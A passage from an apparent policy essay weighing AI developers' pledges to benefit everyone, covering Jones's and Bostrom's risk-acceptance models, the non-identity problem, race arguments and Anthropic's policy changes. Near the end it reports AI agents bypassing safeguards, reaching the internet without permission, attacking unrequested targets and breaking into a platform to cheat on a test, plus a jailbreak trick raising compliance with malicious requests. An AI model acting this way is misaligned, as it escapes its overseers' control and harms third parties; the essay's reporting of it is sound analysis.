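where $U$ is the total well-being of everyone who lives, with less weight on later years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in several cases, including an extreme one in which AI makes consumption infinite at once.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
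| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\gamma = 1.01$ (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, well-being from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would add little to the well-being Americans already have. This ceiling does not apply to the benefits of living longer. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive.

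With $\gamma$ at 2 and 10% growth, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. But this assumes that mortality would never fall without AI, whereas Amodei expects human medicine to keep advancing. Jones does not calculate a case where mortality falls without AI, but his formula can be extended to one. The acceptable risk drops to about 14% if medicine without AI would also halve mortality after 25 years, and to about 4% if it would do so immediately.

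Jones concedes that his model has other omissions, including that spending on safety might reduce the risk and that it might be best to wait until it does. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to decisions about pausing. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause could be optimal in some cases. Jones also treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse.

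*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* states that the model assumes a planner who maximizes total well-being and a society that can decide about AI collectively, which it calls "a big if". Such a planner can approve a risk that is bad for some people. Jones notes that poor people would generally accept larger gambles for higher living standards than rich people would, so launching advanced AI might be a good bet for a poor farmer but a bad one for a rich shareholder.

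### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Some opponents of AGI compare building it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparisons have different baselines, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, while a patient who refuses the operation still has a fatal condition. Without superintelligence, Bostrom writes, 170,000 people will go on dying every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

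His simplest calculation considers only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the probability that an immediate launch kills everyone, average life expectancy rises as long as

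$$(1 - x) \cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

These are averages, and people have very different numbers of years left. Suppose superintelligence gives everyone 20 more years. An 85-year-old woman with 6 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 77%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only at a risk below 22%. A launch with a 30% risk would raise average life expectancy while lowering the child's. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

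Waiting may make a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom writes $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The probability of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$ as safety research advances. The best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{p_0 (m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or no time at all if this is negative. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the answer is a little over nine years. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. In a more detailed version, he assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He concludes that it would often be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying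 it.

The answer depends heavily on how long people would live without superintelligence. If they could expect 80 more years instead of 40, the eight-month wait in the first example would grow to more than six years. Bostrom similarly says that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90% without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to survive that long.

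His assumption that the yearly risk of death stays constant also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If 2.5% of 8 billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today are young enough that their risk is low now and will rise later. The best wait is therefore probably longer than the formula implies.

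In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In an introductory note to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this isn't enough, because Bostrom considers only people alive today, and only their own well-being rather than everything they care about. Häggström himself cares about future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, though he offers this as a guess and cites no survey.

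He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would stand even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, just as a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would raise her life expectancy.

In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic says the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, so working out what that part implies is worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it also means nobody should treat the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk.

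Bostrom adds in a footnote that $x$ could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would then count the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. A person who doesn't know whether she would survive faces the same odds of dying in both cases. But a developer who had promised to benefit everyone would be certain to break that promise with the first launch and would have a 3% chance of keeping it with the second.

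### People who exist in only one of the two worlds

Everyone in Bostrom's calculation is already alive, so each of them can be better or worse off in one world than in the other. The pledges are not restricted to people already alive, and Anthropic's purpose refers to the long term. Advanced AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, because the egg and sperm are different. After a few generations, the world with advanced AI and the world without it would have hardly anyone in common.

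The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem, and *Future generations* (Parfit, 1982) applies it to long-term policies such as using up natural resources. Suppose a community uses up its resources, and people two centuries later are poor as a result. If the community had conserved the resources, other people would have lived instead. As long as the poor people's lives are worth living, the policy isn't worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong. That judgment conflicts with the person-affecting intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for someone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*).

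In the formula for benefit, $w_i(z)$ is undefined if person $i$ does not exist in the baseline. Suppose that with advanced AI everyone in 2200 is at 80 on the well-being scale, and that without it different people would have lived, all at 60. Nobody at 80 is better off than she would have been, because without AI she would not have been born. If AI instead leaves everyone at 30, nobody is worse off than she would have been, for the same reason. Neither a developer nor its critics can therefore use this comparison to show whether the developer kept a promise to the people of 2200.

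Some philosophers accept the conclusion and hold that acts of this kind are not wrong. Others compare outcomes without asking whether the same people live in them, so a world at 80 is better than a world at 60. This works well if both worlds have the same number of people. If they don't, we have to decide how to weigh population size. Adding up everyone's well-being leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats avoiding such results as part of the challenge for any solution.

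Jones's planner adds up well-being in this way. In his model, lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts all the extra people. Jones recalculated the case of infinite consumption with much more weight on the future. With $\gamma$ at 2, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality, but fell from 7% to 3% if it doesn't. The risk worth taking for later generations therefore depends on a disputed view about population, as well as on forecasts about AI.

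Parfit (2017) later proposed a middle position in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*. If being born into a good life counts as a benefit, a world at 80 can benefit its people more than a world at 60 would have benefited the different people born into it. He would weigh both the total benefit and how much each person receives, so large benefits to each of a few people can outweigh tiny benefits to a great many.

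Another reply treats humanity as a group that continues while its members change, just as a school can improve even though its pupils leave. On this view, AI can benefit humanity in 2200 without making any individual better off than she would otherwise have been. That fits OpenAI's older phrase "humanity as a whole" better than "all of humanity". If the baseline is a world without AI, a promise to benefit each person can cover people already alive, but almost no one born generations later.

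## The world in which a rival builds it first

Many people who run AI companies think a world without advanced AI is not a real alternative. They argue that if somebody is going to build it anyway, the fair comparison is with what a worse builder would do. This argument is slightly older than OpenAI, and the rival in it has changed several times since.

### From Google to authoritarian states

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up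 investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would support all regulation. A month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment".

Altman didn't explain in the email why Google's AI would be worse. Musk gave a reason in February 2016, when he wrote that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was worried that one company would hold too much power, which is different from worrying that a careless company would cause an accident.

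Altman also didn't discuss how Google might react to a new competitor. On the day OpenAI launched, he told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk called for a "high sense of urgency". Competing for staff doesn't prove that either laboratory's research went faster, but OpenAI was clearly responding to its rival from the start. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. His reply addressed the danger of someone copying OpenAI's work, but not the danger of OpenAI's presence making others hurry.

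In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. Anyone who takes part only to keep a worse builder from winning ought to accept a promise like this, because if the leader is careful there is no worse builder to beat. But OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a competitor was careful enough, which makes the promise easy to avoid.

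The Charter's promise is missing from the principles that Altman published in April 2026. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could include helping a competitor, but the principles don't commit OpenAI to stop competing with one. He also says the company will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he doesn't mention this omission. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the company may regard the promise as still in force.

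In more recent statements the rival is often a state. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This combines the no-AI baseline, in which nobody else builds it, with the rival-first baseline, in which an authoritarian state does. People's losses could differ enormously between the two, and telling which one they would face would require a forecast about other builders.

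Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks it's possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this last point. So being better than the rival is not enough for him, whereas someone who cared only about beating an authoritarian state might carry on without that belief, as long as the state's AI would be more dangerous still.

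The American government's position has been mixed. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had not gained much traction at the federal level (Anthropic, 2026). By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei, who wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, welcomed this. A government sets up a hotline because it expects to influence what the other side does, but the simplest versions of the race argument treat the rival's behaviour as fixed.

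### How Anthropic changed its comparison

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The original 2023 version matched levels of capability with safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

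Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, uses a different comparison. Anthropic says its earlier policy aimed to bring its models' "absolute risk levels" down to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused to work on safety while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

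Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation likely enough to prepare for. It kept the remark in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. So the company changed its commitments because of a forecast, without claiming that its caution had already made the world more dangerous. Preparing early is reasonable, since a company that waited until it had fallen behind might be too late to help. But readers can't check the forecast against anything that has happened, and it gave the company that made it more freedom.

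In its February announcement, Anthropic also said that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without help from others. As an example, it cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible". This is a good reason not to promise the safeguards, but it doesn't justify building the models without them, because the old policy already required a pause in that case. Only the claim that the world could become less safe if Anthropic paused alone supports dropping that requirement.

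In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause could fairly complain about the broken promise, even if the new policy leads to better outcomes.

The difference between absolute risk and a company's contribution to everyone's risk depends on the kind of danger. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its own system and causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the total risk is

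$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$$

If one developer withdraws and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 7.8%. That drop of 1.8 percentage points is almost all of the developer's own 2%. Suppose instead that a terrorist wants help making a pathogen and that any of the five models would give it. Withdrawing one model changes nothing, because the terrorist can use another. Each company could truthfully say that its model adds no risk, even though the five together make the attack possible.

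Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid the risks other companies pose, but the five companies acting together could avoid them, as could a government that can regulate all of them.

The current policy limits how Anthropic can use the argument. If the company judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief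 executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. Readers should then be able to see both the absolute and the marginal risk, although these will be Anthropic's own estimates.

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic uses a baseline that doesn't change when competitors release new models. One of the policy's thresholds is for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a model released in 2026 still counts as dangerous even if a rival released an equally dangerous one in 2025.

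The policy also has commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay until it can, unless it loses its significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary.

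These commitments follow from the race argument, because they require caution when there is no worse rival to beat. But they depend on evidence that companies may lack. Suppose two equally careful companies are equally advanced and can't see inside each other's laboratories. Neither has a clear lead or strong evidence that the other is safe, so commitments like these don't require either to delay. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to its own judgment.

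### Three comparisons that people run together

"If we don't do this, somebody worse will" can mean at least three things.

The claim that advanced AI benefits everyone can mean that people are better off if this developer builds it first than if a rival does. Altman's 2015 email uses this rival-first baseline. The comparison shows who ought to win, if there has to be a winner. But a company can choose only whether to enter the race, and it may lose after changing how everyone else behaves. Even the company that would be the best winner may make the race more dangerous by joining it.

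A claim of benefit can also mean that the world is better with this developer than it would have been without it. Amodei makes this comparison in November. If Anthropic behaved as its founders intended, he writes, AI could be less dangerous overall than it would have been without the company. This developer-absent baseline accounts for everything that follows from the company's existence, including safety research that others copy, competitors that speed up in response, and employees who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

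Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". It aims to show that a company can act responsibly and to use competition to spread good practices, which he says is different from racing to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. For example, many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some good practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, Anthropic could make the world better even if a rival built advanced AI first, and an argument based only on who is first would leave this out.

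Finally, the sentence can mean that people would be worse off if this developer paused now. This is a narrower question than whether the company should ever have existed. If Anthropic stopped work tomorrow, its published research would remain, along with any habits its competitors had picked up and any acceleration it had already caused. A company could therefore have been harmful to found and still be harmful to pause, if it has already sped up AI development and a pause would remove only its restraining influence. Or founding it may have done a lot of good through ideas that everyone now uses, while its next model adds mainly risk.

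Whether a rival would build it first also depends on how long the pause lasts. In November, Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also pushed back its next model. If its closest rival is three months behind, a 14-day wait uses up less than a sixth of the lead. Anthropic would still get there first, so the prospect of the rival winning isn't an argument against the wait. A two-year pause, however, could let the rival overtake it. Anthropic's policy describes one developer pausing while the others move ahead, which fits a long pause much better than a short one.

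The three questions can have different answers, but a speaker can easily move from one to another. Someone might defend the founding of a company by saying that an authoritarian state must not win, then defend its next model by saying that the founding did good, and then reject a two-week delay by saying that stopping is impossible. Each statement could be true and still not support the decision it is used to defend.

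### The argument in numbered form

Written out in full, the race-based justification has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whichever developer abstains.
2. The rival's version would be worse for people than ours.
3. Our taking part makes the result better than our abstaining would.
4. An outcome that is better than what would otherwise have happened benefits people.

The conclusion is that our taking part benefits people.

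Premises 3 and 4 are enough for the conclusion. The other two are meant to persuade us of premise 3, and in speeches and interviews, speakers often give them in its place. A speaker says that AI is coming anyway and that the rival is dangerous, and leaves the audience to infer that his company should join in.

Premise 1 is that if any one developer abstains from building advanced AI, another will build it. It doesn't follow that someone would still build it if every developer abstained, or if governments stopped them all. In his 2015 email, Altman makes the stronger claim that nobody can stop humanity as a whole. A developer deciding alone needs only Premise 1. But if the developer then concludes that no agreement to slow down could ever work, that conclusion requires the stronger claim.

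Premise 3 also doesn't specify who would be better off. A company that has promised to benefit everyone needs each person to be better off, not just the total to be higher. Premise 4, that an outcome can count as a benefit merely because something worse would have happened otherwise, is a separate point of dispute.

### Why a worse rival is not enough

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true while premise 3 is false, because a new competitor may make the rival hurry. Suppose that the rival, working alone, would take ten years and test its systems fairly thoroughly. With a competitor close behind, it takes five years and skips much of the testing. The rival would have built its AI anyway, and that AI would have been worse than the developer's. But by competing, the developer has made the rival's AI even worse, and the rival may still finish first.

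The example of the three groups shows how this could happen. In the rival-first world, the shareholder is at 40, the clerk at 20 and the farmer at 10. Suppose the rival in that world won a hard race against the developer. If the developer had never entered, the rival would have taken its time and left them at 70, 40 and 25.

| World | Shareholder | Clerk | Farmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer races and wins | 90 | 45 | 30 |
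| The developer races and the rival wins | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Average, if each has an even chance | 65 | 32.5 | 20 |
| The developer never enters | 70 | 40 | 25 |

The rival will build advanced AI unless the developer builds it first. Even when the rival doesn't rush, its version is worse for all three groups than the developer's. But if the developer enters the race with an even chance of winning, everyone's expected result falls, by 5 points for the shareholder and the farmer and by 7.5 for the clerk.

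A general condition follows. Let $w_i(D)$ be how person $i$ fares if the developer races and wins, $w_i(R)$ how she fares if it races and the rival wins, and $w_i(A)$ how she fares if the developer is absent. If the developer wins with probability $p$ and the rival wins otherwise, entering improves her expected result only if

$$p > \frac{w_i(A) - w_i(R)}{w_i(D) - w_i(R)}.$$

The shareholder gains in expectation if the developer's chance of winning is above 60%, the farmer if it is above 75% and the clerk if it is above 80%. At a 70% chance, the shareholder would gain in expectation and the other two would lose. Everyone would gain only if the chance were above 80%.

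The rival-first baseline hides all of this. If the developer races and wins, the three groups are only 20, 5 and 5 points better off than if it had never entered, and it exposed them to a large loss to achieve that. Measured against the rival-first world in the second row of the table, it can claim gains of 50, 25 and 20 points, even though its own entry helped to create that world.

Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to pull others upwards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy overall, and he says it has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead several times for the sake of its mission. Premise 3 depends on how much Anthropic has sped up the field, which he doesn't estimate in this passage.

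Besides hurry, premise 3 can fail if the developer makes no difference, either because the rival ignores it and wins or because another careful company would have done the same work.

### The argument at its strongest

A defender of the race can avoid most of these difficulties by giving up the claim that her company has to be first. She can argue instead that being at the frontier lets it influence how everyone builds AI, including the rival. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish methods that others adopt, and show legislators that a safety rule is practical by already following it. OpenAI made a similar argument in its Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

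In the example, suppose the developer's influence is strong enough that even if a rival wins the race, the three groups end up at 75, 42 and 27, compared with 70, 40 and 25 without the developer. Entering then helps everyone whether or not the developer wins, so the condition on $p$ disappears. If the developer's influence is weaker than the hurry it causes, the condition comes back. A defender therefore has to argue that her company's effect on caution outweighs its effect on haste, which is a factual claim and far more specific than saying that the rival is dangerous.

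When a company enters the race also matters. In 2015 Altman proposed a project to challenge what he saw as one leading company, and a serious second competitor can greatly change the leader's behaviour. A company that joins when five others are already racing probably speeds up the others less. It may also have less influence, but the balance between influence and added speed could well be better than for the first challenger. On this point the argument is stronger for a careful latecomer than for the company that started the race.

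Very large stakes also help the argument. Suppose a developer's participation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone from 10% to 9%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation, so even a small influence might justify a great deal of effort and money. But a developer that raises the risk from 10% to 11% adds 80 million expected deaths. A small mistake about premise 3 therefore turns a very good decision into a very bad one, and the people making that decision have careers and shares that depend on the developer taking part.

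To be consistent, a developer who relies on this version of the argument should also accept some limits. If a careful competitor is ahead, she has no worse rival to beat, so she should be willing to help that competitor, as OpenAI promised in 2018. If she is well ahead, she should use part of her lead to work on safety, as Anthropic says it would. If she sees a chance of an agreement that would slow everyone down, she should work for it, because premise 1 assumes only that she can't stop the others by abstaining alone. The argument also supports taking part but not any particular speed, so a company could accept all four premises and still be wrong to release its next model this month.

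## Whether the rival would build it anyway, and worse

The race-based justification holds only if someone else would build advanced AI anyway, their version would be worse, and the developer improves matters by taking part. The evidence that a rival would build it anyway is strongest for other American companies, while the evidence that a rival's version would be worse is strongest for authoritarian states. A developer that uses the best evidence for each claim may therefore be describing two different rivals.

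### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to December 2025, American companies had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI has also compared closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for hacking and similar tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier.

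Other measures make the race look closer. An article in China's state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), cites a Stanford report that puts the best American models only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese ones. Both findings could be right, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close, and a follower that trains its models to do well on public tests may look closer than it is.

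American companies are closer to one another in AI capability than to their Chinese competitors. In Epoch's data for November and December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, with overlapping margins of error. The Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the same two months, scored about 145. If Anthropic had closed that winter, two other American companies would have been at its level. So premise 1 is close to certain for a single company, as long as its rivals include the other American companies.

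The claim that a rival would build it anyway is less certain for the whole American industry, because a follower's speed depends partly on the leader. Chinese companies can learn from American products, train their own models on those products' answers, and buy or rent American chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's 2026 essay on two scenarios for 2028 similarly urges democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up. If American decisions affect China's progress this much, that progress can't be treated as fixed.

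Suppose a follower is seven months behind and moves at the leader's speed while it has someone to copy, but at half that speed on its own. If the leader pauses for two years, the follower draws level after seven months. Over the remaining 17 months it gains a lead of eight and a half months, half what the measured gap alone would suggest. *America First* says it is plausible that slowing the American laboratories would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. Nobody has measured how fast the followers would move alone.

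### What China's government wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI first. He thinks the government has mostly tried to spread useful AI through the economy. A plan China's State Council issued in August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI devices and agents.

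Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does little to refute the claim that somebody in China would eventually build advanced AI. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of working towards superintelligence. A Chinese company could get there without a government crash programme, and the government could then take control of the result. Governments also hide military projects. The argument matters much more for how China would respond to an American slowdown, because a government that isn't trying to win has less reason to exploit it.

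Public statements in autumn 2026 don't fit the usual picture of an eager China and a reluctant America. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping, meeting Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump opposed global AI rules the same day, saying they could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China.

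Xi's words are weak evidence, though. The country that is behind gains the most if everyone slows down, so it loses little by calling for restraint. Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about Americans. Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who in effect states premise 1 from the Chinese side when he says that the American companies calling for a slowdown "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

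The two governments have nevertheless agreed on some things. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and the hotline for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In an interview afterwards, he announced an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and he insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

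None of these agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips, over Beijing's objections. But the agreements are evidence against the strongest form of premise 1, that rivals this hostile could never agree to anything that constrains them.

### What happened when companies slowed down

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic then put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Pre-training is the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*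 (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, during which smaller research projects continue and make up some of the lost time.

Both companies had argued that competition limits how much they can slow down, yet both slowed down somewhat. Their competitors' public response was encouraging. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

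It is much easier for a company to endorse restraint than to delay development. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. He also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

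The delays are also too short to reveal much about rivals. Training and releasing a frontier model takes months, so a competitor that decided in September to exploit OpenAI's delay might have nothing to show for it by December. Amodei's September essay also implies a limit on how long a delay could last. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so a delay that short doesn't test whether China would overtake.

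A rival could respond to a longer pause in at least three ways. A commenter called Larks set them out in the online discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay against the idea that AGI is inevitable. The rival might take a commanding lead and then have plenty of time for safety. It might pause too, because it no longer had to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips.

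Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI races, replied that all three are possible but that he expects the gap to close. If the US slows down alone and early, it loses time it could have used for safety later, when the systems are most dangerous. He supports an agreement in which both governments restrain their own companies, and compares a one-sided pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and hoping for the best. This is a serious argument against a long American pause without China, but not against a short one.

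Amodei once told ChinaTalk that both countries would have good reason to keep pushing AI forward "absent very strong evidence of danger". In September 2026 he wrote that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, and he called for the industry to slow down. If evidence of danger can change his mind, it might also change minds in Beijing, and whether the rival keeps building would then depend on how persuasive that evidence is.

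### Whether the rival would be worse

A rival could be worse because its systems are more likely to go wrong, or because the people who control them would use them badly. Amodei, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, makes both claims about China. He writes that Chinese projects will run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily.

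Some test results support the first claim. Anthropic's essay on 2028, as summarised by gu-log (2026), cites a US government finding on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That difference is large enough to matter, although the finding comes from an American agency and newer models have since overtaken the one tested. The test also measured how easily people can misuse a model, which is little guide to whether its developer could lose control of it.

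Incidents in 2026 count against the claim that American companies are carefully preventing loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei warns against dismissing this as one company's failure, because "similar, though less severe" incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Being American, or being concerned about safety, has not been enough to prevent such incidents. They don't show that Chinese companies are any safer, and a company that investigates and publishes its own failures will look worse than one that hides them.

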